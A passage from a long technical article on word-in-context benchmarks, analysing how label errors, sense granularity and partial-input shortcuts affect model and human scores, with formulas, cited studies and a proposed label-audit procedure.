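| picture | "a depressing picture of life in Poland" / "no clear picture of himself or his world" | Different | 18 | 7 |
| take | "Do you take sugar in your coffee?" / "A reading was taken" (of earth tremors) | Different | 4 | 21 |

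Most people rejected the gold label for "line", "fall" and "picture", and only 52% of all votes matched the labels. These pairs aren't typical of WiC, because Declerck and colleagues list those three among the items they consider ambiguous or wrong. English may also have been a second language for many participants.

The original human study contains a hint of the same problem. If two annotators each match 80% of the labels and their mismatches are unrelated, they should agree with each other on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). WiC's two annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs they both annotated. If each matched 80% of the labels on those pairs, both contradicted the label on about 10% of them.

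That is only five pairs, so it is weak evidence. The result could mean that some labels are wrong, or that ordinary readers share a standard for "same meaning" that differs from WordNet's.

### The 150 pairs where GPT-4o disagreed

When the prompt asked about "the same" meaning, GPT-4o disagreed with WiC's gold label on 150 of the 638 development pairs, and Hayashi examined all 150. The target word was a noun in 82 of these pairs, and 35 of those 82 labels looked doubtful. In 26 cases the label was "same" but the meanings seemed different, and in 9 it was the other way round. GPT-4o may therefore have been right in 43% of the disagreements about nouns.

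The 35 doubtful labels make up 5.5% of the development set, if we count every verb label as correct. They make up nearly 9% of the set's noun pairs, which number about 396.

For the 68 verb pairs, Hayashi mostly recorded what kind of difference might explain the disagreement, such as a different type of object, without counting doubtful labels in the same way. One of these pairs, "Brush aside the objections" and "Brush the dust from the jacket", has the gold label "same". Hayashi classed it as idiom or collocation, but many readers would call the label wrong. A full count of doubtful verb labels could add considerably to the 35.

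Another judge might accept some of the labels that Hayashi doubted. Zhou and colleagues had people re-examine models' errors on similar pairs, and likewise attributed many of the errors to ambiguous labels or different sense boundaries.

A bigger limitation is that Hayashi looked only at pairs on which GPT-4o disagreed with the label, and correcting those labels can only raise the model's score. Switching the 35 doubtful labels would raise it from 76.5% to 82.0%. The other 488 labels may include mistakes that GPT-4o repeated, and correcting those would lower the score.

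*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) has the same gap. It attributes 13 of GPT-4o's 31 disagreements with human labels to annotator error, but acknowledges that annotators may also have mislabeled examples where the model agreed with them.

### What random label errors do to a score

Suppose a model gives the true answer for a share a of the pairs, and a share e of the labels are wrong. If the label errors are random, they are equally likely whether the model is right or wrong on a pair. The model then matches the label in two situations:

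- It is right and the label is right, which happens for a(1 − e) of the pairs.
- It is wrong and the label is wrong, which happens for (1 − a)e of the pairs. With only two possible answers, two wrong answers always match.

The score is the sum:

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 82%. The better model's lead shrinks from 5 points to 4. A perfect model would score 90%, while random guessing would still score 50%.

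The formula also works in reverse:

a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

With the same 10% label error rate, the annotators' 80% would correspond to a true accuracy of 87.5%. Two such annotators making unrelated mistakes would agree with each other on 78% of pairs, close to the 80% that Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados found. These figures are consistent with 10% of WiC's labels being wrong, but they don't establish it, because a shared human standard that differs from WordNet's would produce much the same pattern.

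A label error rate of 10% would not fully explain why the best fine-tuned models stopped at about 78%. By the formula, their true accuracy would still be only 85%.

### When a model repeats the labels' mistakes

Label errors are often systematic. WiC's training and test pairs come from the same dictionaries and the same automatic links between them, so a fault in the dictionaries or links can affect both sets. A model trained on WiC could learn to reproduce the resulting errors, and a model that has memorised the dictionary examples might reproduce them too.

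To allow for this, let c be the share of correct labels that the model matches, and s the share of wrong labels that it reproduces. Then:

observed accuracy = c(1 − e) + s·e

true accuracy = c(1 − e) + (1 − s)e

The score is too high whenever the model reproduces more than half of the wrong labels. Suppose again that 10% of the labels are wrong, and that a model matches 92% of the correct labels and reproduces 80% of the wrong ones. It scores 90.8%, but its true accuracy is 84.8%. It would rank above the model in the earlier example, which scored 86% with a true accuracy of 95%. Errors that a model shares with the labels can therefore reverse the order of two models, rather than just narrow the gap between them as random errors do.

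Something similar happens in image recognition. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. Most of the errors were systematic. On the mislabelled images, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models did, but matched the corrected labels less often. There were too few of these images to change the models' overall rankings, but a modest increase in their share would have done so.

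### lexEN, a repaired benchmark for word sense disambiguation

The fullest recent example of label repair comes from WSD. Philippov and colleagues started from 4,917 items that another team had corrected in 2022. They ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 and flagged an item if the outputs of at least six disagreed with its label, which left 363 items for people to review.

Three professional lexicographers judged each flagged item independently. They saw the sentence in context and the full list of WordNet senses, but not the existing label or any model's answer. They could also say that no answer was possible. If at least two chose the same sense, that sense became the new label. Otherwise, Philippov and colleagues removed the item.

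They changed 211 labels, confirmed 96 and removed 56 items. One corrected item was about American companies with stakes in "auctioned fields". The old label gave "field" the sense of cleared land, but all three lexicographers chose the sense of an area with something valuable underground, as in an oil field. One removed item described political leaders who were "mute", but WordNet's only sense of the word was being unable to speak because of deafness.

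Philippov and colleagues then scored the same answers from each system against three sets of labels for the 4,861 remaining items.

| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | lexEN labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

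ConSeC and SANDWiCH are specialised systems trained on sense-labelled text. SANDWiCH came first with the original labels, but with the lexEN labels it scored about 10 points below the three large language models, whose scores are too close to rank reliably. One likely reason is that SANDWiCH had learned some of the same mistakes found in the original test labels.

An experiment with the training data supports this. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel SemCor, the corpus that systems such as ConSeC are trained on, and retrained three older systems on the new labels. The systems improved by several points on test sets with the older human labels, so some of their earlier errors must have come from the training labels.

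The flagging method could have favoured GPT-5.5, because a label could change only if GPT-5.5 had disagreed with it. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the flagging was finished, gained 3.3 points from the lexEN corrections, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5, so the corrections are unlikely to reflect only GPT-5.5's biases.

They could still reflect tendencies that large models share. On the reviewed items that stayed in the benchmark, the three leading models agreed with one another far more than with the lexicographers (average kappa 0.788 against 0.549). For one sentence about a "negotiation text", all three models gave the same answer as the old label, which all three lexicographers rejected.

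The lexicographers often disagreed among themselves too. Across the 363 items, their Fleiss's kappa was 0.537, and all three chose the same sense only 35.5% of the time. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses and compared the same choices again, kappa rose to 0.740. Much of the disagreement was therefore about fine distinctions between senses, and better proofreading of the labels wouldn't remove it.

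### What carries over to WiC

lexEN doesn't provide an error rate for WiC. Its 211 changed labels are about 4% of the items, but Philippov and colleagues reviewed only flagged items and don't know how many errors remain among the other 4,554. Its labels also came about differently. Annotators had assigned senses to words in running text, while WiC's sentences are examples that dictionary makers wrote or chose for a particular sense. WiC's errors are more likely to come from faulty links between dictionaries, or from senses that ordinary readers wouldn't separate.

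A wrong sense label also doesn't always produce a wrong WiC label. If both sentences in a pair are labeled with the same incorrect sense, the answer "same" is still right, but if only one is mislabeled, the WiC label may be wrong.

The 95% scores don't carry over either, because the models chose from a list of senses, which WiC withholds.

The effect on rankings does carry over. Once the best models are a point or two apart, a few percent of wrong labels can decide which comes first. The review procedure also carries over, but agreement between reviewers is weaker evidence. Two lexicographers who pick the same sense out of many are unlikely to have done so by chance, whereas any three reviewers who answer "same" or "different" will produce a majority, even if all of them are guessing.

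### How to audit the labels

Someone auditing a word-in-context test could proceed as follows.

1. Define a wrong label before looking at any pairs. A label can misreport the dictionary, or it can follow the dictionary and still seem wrong to readers. Reviewers need the dictionary to find the first kind of error and should work without it to find the second, so these are separate audits.

2. Flag suspicious pairs with several models from different developers, preferably models that the benchmark won't be used to rank. Fix the flagging rule in advance and try it on a small set of pairs first. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which describes the repair of two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic, recommends such a trial for every new dataset or model.

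3. Add a random control sample of pairs that no model flagged. Mix them in with the flagged pairs so that reviewers can't tell which are which. For a dataset about speakers' characteristics, *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a re-annotation sample with about two disagreements between model and label for every agreement. lexEN has no control sample, and Philippov and colleagues list this among its limitations.

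4. Hide the gold labels and the models' answers from the reviewers, and have them work independently. lexEN's review screen highlighted senses that earlier annotators or models had found plausible, which may have influenced some choices. Let reviewers answer "cannot decide" and give a reason, since such answers can also help to identify unusable pairs.

5. Set a strict rule for changing a label. With five reviewers, for example, the auditor might require all five to reject it. If they were all guessing, this would happen only about 3% of the time, compared with 19% if four votes were enough. Keep a label that most reviewers support, and mark the remaining pairs as disputed or remove them.

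6. Estimate the error rate for flagged and unflagged pairs separately, then combine the two according to how many pairs each group contains.

7. Score every model against both the old and the new labels, and publish each reviewer's answers. Measure human accuracy again on the corrected pairs, with people who took no part in the audit, and compare it with the models' scores on those same pairs.

Hayashi's figures show how much the control sample can matter. Suppose the 35 doubtful labels are wrong, and a control sample of 100 pairs from the other 488 turns up 4 more errors. That suggests about 20 errors among the 488, which brings the total to about 55, or about 8.6% of the development set. GPT-4o would gain 35 correct answers and lose about 20, for a corrected score of about 78.8%. Without the control sample, the corrected score would appear to be 82.0%.

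With four errors found in 100, the true number among the 488 could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 48, so an auditor needs a much larger control sample to settle a difference of one or two points between models.

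## How fine a distinction counts as a different meaning

Some disputes over a label arise because people and models divide a word's senses differently, and better proofreading can't settle those. In the "club" example from Zhou and colleagues, a sports club and a decision-making body were one sense under the human label, but the model classified them as two. Whether the meaning is "the same" depends on how finely the senses of "club" are divided, which a standard word-in-context test doesn't specify.

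### Three ways to divide "club"

HyperDic, an online dictionary built on WordNet, lists 11 senses of *club*. The first is a professional baseball team, and the second is a formal association of people with similar interests, such as a golf club. Merriam-Webster makes "an athletic association or team" one lettered part of a numbered sense that also covers the place where a club meets. CoarseWSD-20, the set of 20 nouns from which Zhou and colleagues made their coarse pairs, has only three senses of the word: an association, a nightclub and a weapon.

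Suppose a test compares the meaning of "club" in "each club played six home games" and "he joined a golf club". The label is "different" under WordNet and "same" under CoarseWSD-20. Under Merriam-Webster, it depends on whether lettered subsenses count as separate meanings or only numbered senses do. WiC should contain no such pair, because WordNet puts both senses in its "group" category and WiC's pruning rule removes "different" pairs that share a category.

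Even when a word has only three broad senses, people can be unsure which one a sentence uses. Loureiro and colleagues chose senses for CoarseWSD-20 that people could easily tell apart, and had annotators label 50 sentences for each word. The annotators got every sentence right for ten of the words but only 86% right for "club", the lowest score. One of the hard sentences was "she was discovered in a club by the record producer peter harris", where "club" could mean a nightclub or an association.

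"Club" is also hard for models. The six models that Zhou and colleagues tested chose the right sense of "club" in 80% of sentences, compared with an average of 93% for all 20 words. On pairs of "club" sentences, they averaged 68% when given the three senses and 60% when not.

### Hauer and Kondrak's equivalence argument

One way out is to adopt a single inventory and define "same meaning" by it. Hauer and Kondrak recommend WordNet for this, on the basis of a formal argument that three tasks are equivalent: the word-in-context task, WSD, and target sense verification, which is the WiC-TSV task of deciding whether a word has one given sense. They argue that a method for solving any of these can solve the other two:

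- To judge a pair with a WSD system, choose the word's sense in each sentence and answer "same" if the two choices match.
- To do WSD with a verification system, ask about each sense in the inventory and return the one that gets a "yes".
- To verify a sense with a word-in-context system, pair the sentence with an example in which the word clearly has that sense, and ask whether the meanings are the same.

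Word sense disambiguation (WSD) can be treated as a series of pair judgments. To find the sense of "club" in "She joined a tennis club last year", a system would compare the sentence with one example sentence for each sense (association, nightclub and weapon) and choose the sense whose example it labels "same".

The argument depends on what Hauer and Kondrak call the sense-meaning hypothesis: uses of a word that share a sense always share a meaning, and uses that differ in sense always differ in meaning. The argument also assumes that a word has exactly one sense in each context. By "sense" they mean a sense in an ideal wordnet with one entry for every distinct concept, and they regard the real WordNet as an imperfect version of it.

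Hauer and Kondrak tested the hypothesis on 60 random pairs from MCL-WiC, whose annotators had used several dictionaries, not just WordNet. Without looking at the labels, they gave each use a WordNet sense, then checked whether the senses matched when the label was "same". The hypothesis held for 55 pairs. In two of the other five, the dataset had treated part of a longer expression as a separate word. In another two, WordNet lacked the right sense, such as the one for an animal breaching the surface of the water.

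The fifth pair used "campaign" in "during the election campaign" and in a sentence about a campaign that had a positive impact on behaviour. MCL-WiC's label was "same". Hauer and Kondrak count this as a labelling error because the Oxford English Dictionary lists the two as separate senses. They explain mismatches on "drive", "wedding" and "analyst" in another sample the same way.

But "campaign" raises the same problem as "club". The MCL-WiC annotators had dictionaries too, and they saw one meaning where Hauer and Kondrak saw two. If every mismatch counts as a mistake in either the label or WordNet, hardly any pair could count against the hypothesis. The 55 matches still show that WordNet's divisions usually agree with those of trained annotators when the sentences are clear.

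Even if the hypothesis is true, the tasks aren't interchangeable as tests. A perfect WSD system would also judge pairs perfectly, but real systems make mistakes, and converting one task into the other changes how much those mistakes matter. In Hauer and Kondrak's own experiments, a WSD system judged 78.5% of pairs from MCL-WiC's development set correctly, while a system trained directly on such pairs scored 88.0%.

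Hauer and Kondrak then used the pair system to do WSD, and it chose the right sense for 47.9% of 455 words. They take this as support for their argument because they had expected only 34%. That was their estimate of the chance of getting every comparison right for a word with 8.5 senses, the average in this test (0.88 to the power of 8.5). But their method picks the sense with the highest score, so it can succeed even if some comparisons are wrong, and they should have expected more than 34%. According to Loureiro and colleagues, always choosing a word's most frequent sense scores 54.5% on the same test.

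The conversion also relies on a list of senses, which a standard word-in-context test does not give the model. This is the main objection of Zhou and colleagues. They accept that resources built for one task can often help with the other, as Mujko and Schlechtweg found when they trained encoders on both, but deny that this makes the tasks equivalent for evaluating a language model.

### What a list of senses changes

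Zhou and colleagues tested their objection by supplying the missing list. They used a large and a small model from each of three families: Llama 3, Llama-based DeepSeek, and Mistral (whose large model is called Mixtral). The coarse test had 2,798 pairs, all built on the 20 nouns in CoarseWSD-20. In the fine test, built from WordNet examples, "leaf" has the same meaning in "leaf a manuscript" and "leaf through a book", but "room" has different meanings in "room for improvement" and "room to pass".

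The models took each test with and without a list of the word's possible senses, and with and without written reasoning before the answer. They also did WSD on single sentences from the coarse set. The table shows the average accuracy of the six models.

| Task | List, reasoning | List, answer only | No list, reasoning | No list, answer only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse pairs | 84.9% | 81.0% | 78.5% | 74.9% |
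| Fine pairs | 71.4% | 71.9% | 66.8% | 67.7% |
| Choosing a sense in one sentence | 92.7% | 86.3% | – | – |

The list raised the average score by 6.4 points on coarse pairs with reasoning and by 4.2 points on fine pairs without reasoning. On coarse pairs with reasoning, Mistral 7B's score fell from 73.0% to 61.5% when it received the list, while the other five models' average rose from 79.6% to 89.6%.

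Most of the improvement came from pairs labeled "same". With reasoning, the list raised accuracy on coarse pairs from 66.4% to 73.8% for "same" pairs and from 93.5% to 95.4% for "different" pairs. The models still answered "different" too often, for 60.8% of pairs with the list and reasoning and 69.1% with neither, when the correct share was 50%.

With the list, the models made slightly fewer mistakes on "different" pairs. They would have made more if the list had simply made them more likely to answer "same", much as changing an adjective in the prompt did in Hayashi's experiments. Calculated from these averages, d′, which measures how well a model tells the two kinds of pair apart, rises from about 1.9 to 2.3.

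There are two possible reasons why listing a word's senses improves a model's score. The list shows which distinctions count, and it also supplies meanings the model may lack, such as "bow" for the front of a ship. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the senses add information of this kind, so sense granularity can't explain the whole gain. A tester could separate the two effects by describing how broad the senses should be without defining them. Any improvement would then have to come from a clearer boundary between meanings.

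The order of the definitions in a list can also bias scores. When Meconi and colleagues shuffled the definitions in a WSD experiment, the average score of 16 models fell from 76.5% to 74.7%. The score of the smallest model, with one billion parameters, fell from 56.3% to 40.4%. It had apparently selected options near the top more often, which helps in WordNet because common senses tend to come first.

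### When annotators sided with the model

To find out what kinds of mistakes the models made, Zhou and colleagues had people review a sample of answers that didn't match the labels, each of which included written reasoning. An annotator first judged the pair without seeing the model's response, then read the response and decided what, if anything, was wrong with it.

| Annotators' judgment | Coarse pairs | Fine pairs |
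| --- | --- | --- |
| The model was right | 39 | 76 |
| It misread the word in at least one sentence | 54 | 19 |
| It understood both uses but gave the wrong answer | 21 | 33 |
| Other or undecided | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 120 | 140 |

On the fine pairs, annotators agreed with the model in 76 of 140 cases, or 54%, and found a misreading in only 19. A wrong answer on a fine pair is therefore poor evidence that a model has misunderstood the word. Misreadings were more common on the coarse pairs, where they made up 45% of the sample.

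If the same 54% applied to all errors on fine pairs, the models' accuracy with reasoning and no list would rise from 66.8% to about 85%. That estimate is probably too high, because the annotators reviewed only answers that didn't match the labels. They might also have rejected some answers that did match. A fluent explanation could also have persuaded an annotator who initially disagreed.

Annotators also recorded whether the model distinguished meanings too finely or too coarsely. On coarse pairs, it was too fine in 32 cases and never too coarse. On fine pairs, it was too fine in 31 cases and too coarse in 14. These counts exceed the number of wrong final answers in the table, so annotators must have marked such problems in other cases too. Even so, these models clearly tend to split meanings that people keep together.

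### Does comparing two uses add difficulty?

Zhou and colleagues take the drop from 92.7% on single sentences to 84.9% on coarse pairs as a sign that judging a pair is harder than choosing a sense. A calculation they don't make suggests that most of the drop would occur even if the two senses were compared without error.

Suppose a word has two senses, and a model has a 92.7% chance of choosing the right one in each sentence, independently of the other. If both choices are right, so is its answer about the pair. If both are wrong, the answer is still right: two uses of the same sense both get the other sense, and two uses of different senses swap. The expected accuracy is therefore

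0.927² + 0.073² = 0.865, or 86.5%

That is only 1.6 points above the 84.9% that the models actually scored.

Nine of the 20 words have more than two senses, though, which makes it less likely that a mistake will turn a "different" pair into an apparent match. Let p be the chance of choosing the right sense, k the number of senses, and q = (1 − p)/(k − 1) the chance of choosing any particular wrong one. With equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs,

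expected accuracy = ½ [1 + (p − q)²]

This simplifies the calculation Hauer and Kondrak used to predict how well their WSD system would judge pairs. They predicted 77.9%, and the system scored 78.5%.

The next table shows the formula's result for each model, using the real number of senses for each word. The last column gives the scores when the models first chose a sense for each sentence and a program then compared the choices.

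| Model | One sentence | Expected on pairs | Actual, judging pairs directly | Actual, choosing senses first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.0% | 94.8% | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek 70B | 95.2% | 91.9% | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 93.7% | 89.6% | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 91.4% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.1% | 84.2% | 83.5% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89.2% | 82.9% | 61.5% | 82.3% |

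The first five models averaged 89.6%, against an expected 89.3%, so there is no sign that comparing two uses was hard for them once they could choose the senses. Mistral 7B, however, scored 21 points below expectation when it judged pairs directly, and almost exactly as expected when a program made the comparison.

Mistral's problem may have more to do with the prompt than with comparing meanings, since it scored 73.0% on the same pairs without the list of senses. It may have struggled to handle two sentences, the list and several instructions at once.

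The calculation assumes that a model is equally accurate on every word, that all wrong senses are equally likely, and that mistakes in the two sentences are unrelated. The last assumption is doubtful, because a model that always mistakes a double bass for a bass guitar will make the same mistake in two sentences about double basses and still correctly answer "same". The large DeepSeek model beat its expected score by 4 points, so the estimate is too rough to detect small effects, but Mistral's 21-point shortfall is far too big to be explained by that roughness.

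For the five models other than Mistral 7B, removing the list of senses lowered accuracy more than adding a second sentence did. They averaged 93.5% on single sentences and 89.6% on pairs with the list, a drop of about 4 points, and lost another 10 points on pairs without it. These figures apply to 20 nouns with fairly distinct senses. Some of the 10-point drop must come from losing the information in the list, as well as the boundary it sets between senses.

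### Explaining a meaning without choosing a sense

If models often understand a word but divide its senses differently from the dictionary, they should do better when they can explain the meaning in their own words. Meconi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. When the models chose among WordNet's definitions, GPT-4o scored 82.3% and Llama 81.4%. When they freely explained what a word meant in sentences from the same benchmark, an expert rated 96% of both models' explanations as good.

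The models also wrote dictionary-style definitions, which the expert compared with WordNet's. About 90% of GPT-4o's definitions showed that it had understood the word, and 6% were wrong. The 90% included 10.75% that were too specific, which fits the tendency to draw boundaries too finely.

The 14-point gap between explaining and choosing exists partly because choosing is harder, since a good explanation can fit two neighbouring senses. One sentence in the benchmark was about vulnerable countries holding big polluters to account. WordNet has separate senses for a country as a political body and as the people who live there, and GPT-4o chose the wrong one. A free explanation of "countries" could be good without making that distinction.

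Most of GPT-4o's errors involved fine distinctions between senses, but some did not. In a sample of 400 WSD items, it made 70 errors, of which Meconi and colleagues classed 45 as borderline and 25 as serious. One serious error was taking "started to cross the street" to mean that someone had jumped in surprise. A human expert made 35 errors on the same items, only two of them serious. If borderline answers count as correct, GPT-4o scores 93.75% and the expert 99.5%.

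Today's leading models are much better at applying a list of senses, and scored about 95% in the tests by Philippov and colleagues. But GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 66.3% on the 307 items that lexicographers had reviewed and kept. These items are unusually hard because GPT-5.5 had disagreed with their earlier labels.

Philippov and colleagues then merged related senses and rescored the same answers. For example, the lexicographers had disagreed over whether "says" in a news quotation meant expressing something in words or stating an opinion, and the merged inventory treats these as one sense. The three models' average rose to 87.0%. With three other coarse inventories, it was between 78.3% and 81.2%. The average for the same answers therefore ranged from 66% to 87%, depending on the sense inventory.

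Some of that rise is automatic, because merging senses can turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse. To measure this effect, Philippov and colleagues also merged senses at random, in groups of the same sizes. Random merging added 9 to 10 points on average, while their original merging added 19 to 22. About half of the gain therefore came from merging the particular senses that the models had confused.

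In a word-in-context test, merging senses could also lower a score. If "baseball team" and "association" become one sense, the label for a pair that contrasts them changes from "different" to "same", and a model that answered "different" loses a point. If a dataset recorded the sense of each use as well as the final label, testers could rescore the same answers under several sense inventories and see how much a model's score depends on the inventory.

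## Answering without the word's meaning

A model can give the right answer without using the target word's meaning. Liu and colleagues found this when they compared older datasets with AM2iCo. In German XL-WiC, a version of BERT that saw only the target word got 80% of the answers right, while an annotator who read both sentences got 74%. In English WiC, a version that saw both sentences with the target word hidden scored 65.1%, two points lower than with the word visible.

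In both cases the model used a shortcut, a cue that predicts the gold label without requiring the word's meaning in context. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), three members of the AM2iCo team, developed a more general test for such cues and ran it on both models and people in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*.

### Hiding part of the question

They trained and tested separate copies of BERT on four versions of each dataset:

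- Full: both sentences, with the target word visible.
- Context only: both sentences, with a blank in place of the target word.
- Word only: the target word from each sentence and nothing else.
- Label only: nothing visible, so BERT can learn only how common each label is.

Without retraining, a model might do badly on sentences with a blank simply because it had been trained on whole ones. Training on blanks lets it learn to use whatever clues the rest of the sentence contains.

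People also answered the context-only questions for WiC, German XL-WiC and the English-Chinese part of AM2iCo. Two annotators each judged 100 pairs, 50 of which were shared. The instructions encouraged them to guess the missing word first.

The test produces a ratio called the bias:

bias = (partial − label-only) / (full − label-only)

"Partial" is the context-only or word-only score. A bias of 0 means the visible part was no help, and a bias of 1 means it was as useful as the full question.

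On AM2iCo, BERT scored 66% with context only and 71% with the full question, while people scored 69% and 87.9%. The labels are balanced, so the label-only score is 50%:

BERT: (66 − 50) / (71 − 50) = 0.76

People: (69 − 50) / (87.9 − 50) = 0.50

People did slightly better than BERT with context only, so BERT's higher bias ratio doesn't mean it got more out of the context. Its ratio is higher because its full score is so much lower. If BERT had scored 87.9% on the full question and still 66% without the word, its ratio would have been 0.42, less than the human figure. The ratio reflects how much seeing the word helped, which was 19 points for people and only 5 for BERT.

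BERT's context and word biases on AM2iCo add up to more than 1, so they aren't shares of a whole either. The sum is that high because some items can be answered from the context alone or from the word alone. BERT scored 61% with only the word, which gives a word bias of 0.52.

The next table applies the formula to the scores Liu and colleagues published for multilingual BERT, again with 50% as the label-only score. It shows AM2iCo with and without its adversarial items, which are made from "same" pairs by moving the target in one sentence to a related word.

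| Dataset | Full | Context only | Word only | Context bias | Word bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WiC | 67.1% | 65.1% | 55.2% | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| XL-WiC, German | 81.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| MCL-WiC, English | 83.3% | 82.6% | 53.4% | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| AM2iCo, German, without adversarial items | 84.2% | 83.6% | 50.0% | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| AM2iCo, German, complete | 80.0% | 73.6% | 66.9% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
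| AM2iCo, Chinese, without adversarial items | 79.8% | 78.2% | 49.0% | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| AM2iCo, Chinese, complete | 71.0% | 66.0% | 61.6% | 0.76 | 0.55 |

A model can often answer from context alone because different senses tend to come up in different topics, as with the trash on a river bed and the glass of water by a bed at night. WiC's pruning rule made the labels clearer, but it probably also strengthened this cue, because the "different" pairs it kept contrast more distant kinds of things.

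### The word that people guessed

With the target word hidden, BERT scored about 65% on WiC and people scored 61%. The human figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so this doesn't show that BERT was better. The instructions also told people to answer "same" if they couldn't decide, which may have lowered their score on "different" pairs. But people match about 80% of WiC's labels when they can see the word, so hiding it lowered their score far more than BERT's.

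One reason is that people filled the blank with a different word. One WiC pair with the gold label "different" is "Google represents a new breed of entrepreneurs" and "The breed of tulip". With "breed" hidden, an annotator guessed "type" and answered "same", which is reasonable, since "type" can mean the same thing in both. After seeing the real word, the annotator changed the answer to "different".

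BERT answered "different" with the word hidden and with "breed" visible. It also answered "different" when the researchers put "type" into both sentences.

They then examined 20 pairs that BERT answered in line with the label but annotators who could not see the word did not. In 11 of these, the annotators had guessed another word that fitted both sentences and justified their answer. When the researchers filled in those guesses, BERT kept its original answer in 7 of the 11 pairs. For example, it still answered "different" for "Kill the engine" and "He kills the ball" after "hit" replaced "kill".

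BERT did change its answer in the other four. Replacing "distance" with "train" in "I could see it in the distance" and "The distance from New York to Chicago" switched its answer from "different" to "same". So BERT didn't ignore the word completely. The sample is also small, and it is one-sided because it contains only pairs that BERT got right and people got wrong. The correct answers for the changed pairs rest on the annotators' judgment, and a dictionary might well list hitting an engine and hitting a ball as different senses.

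### Words that nearly always have the same label

The German result has a different cause. A word-only model can learn that some words are nearly always labelled "same" and others nearly always "different". In German XL-WiC, on average 87% of a word's items share one label. For the surname "Starke", one item pairs a sentence about a Herr Starke with one about a Frau Starke. The item is labelled "same", and a surname presumably allows few "different" pairs.

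Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen measure this with label entropy. If a share p of a word's items have the label "same", the word's entropy is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With base-2 logarithms, H is 0 if all the word's items have the same label and 1 if they are evenly split. The researchers average H over all words that occur more than once in the training data.

Suppose a dataset has three words with four items each. The first word's items are all labelled "same", so its label entropy is 0. The second word has three "same" items out of four, for an entropy of 0.81, and the third is evenly split, for an entropy of 1. The average is 0.60. Someone who knew each word's usual label, but never read a sentence, would get 4, 3 and 2 items right, or 9 out of 12.

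German XL-WiC has an average entropy of 0.21, the lowest of the five datasets measured. English MCL-WiC has 0.30, WiC 0.40, WiC-TSV 0.42 and AM2iCo's Chinese set 0.54. The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithms, so these figures are better for comparing the datasets than for judging any one of them.

Low entropy doesn't always produce a usable shortcut. MCL-WiC has the second-lowest entropy, but BERT scored only 53.4% on it when given just the word. A word's usual label helps only if that word, or one like it, also appears in the test set. Entropy also tends to be low when words have few items. If every word had two items with random labels, half of the words would have an entropy of 0 by chance.

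People presumably get nothing from this cue. The researchers didn't test people on the word alone in WiC or XL-WiC. They assumed a score of 50%, since anyone shown the same word twice would answer "same" every time.

Dataset builders can fairly easily prevent models from predicting the answer from the word alone. For AM2iCo, Liu and colleagues gave each word roughly as many "same" pairs as "different" ones. Without the adversarial items, BERT's word-only scores were 50.0% in German and 49.0% in Chinese.

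### What a context-only score proves

One objection to the context-only test is that a model *should* get most of its information from the sentences. Both sides of a WiC pair have the same word, so for any given word only the sentences can separate a "same" pair from a "different" one.

A second objection is that BERT was trained to fill in blanks. Given "open a window and let in some ___", it may well predict the missing word, "air", and then have a word whose meaning it can compare. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen acknowledge in a footnote that models like BERT may be better than people at using partial input.

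These are good reasons not to call a high context-only score cheating, but they don't make WiC good evidence that BERT uses the word. If one copy of BERT scores 67.1% with the word and another scores 65.1% without it, we can learn very little from the first score about whether the word mattered.

The copy trained on blanks is also a different model from the one being evaluated. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that the copy's score shows only that the visible part of the question contains information about the label. A model trained on the full question may or may not use that information.

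*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested this on natural language inference (NLI), where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) supports a second sentence (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. On one NLI dataset, RoBERTa scored 70% from partial input and 91% from the full input, while guessing would score about 33%.

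Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that could be answered from simple cues alone and edited the surrounding text so that the right answer changed. For the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, they changed the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara. Across 600 edited examples, RoBERTa models trained on full inputs gave the new answer 75% to 90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% of the time for the other. So models that could have relied on the cues often didn't. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input scores "agnostic warning signs".

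The "breed" experiment is the closest WiC comparison to this, and its result is less reassuring because BERT missed most of the changes. But 11 pairs are too few for a firm conclusion.

A low partial-input score doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts either, as *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates with planted cues. The experiment added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis of each NLI item. Only the combination of code words predicted the label, so a model that saw both sentences could score 100% without understanding either, while a partial-input model could not use the cue.

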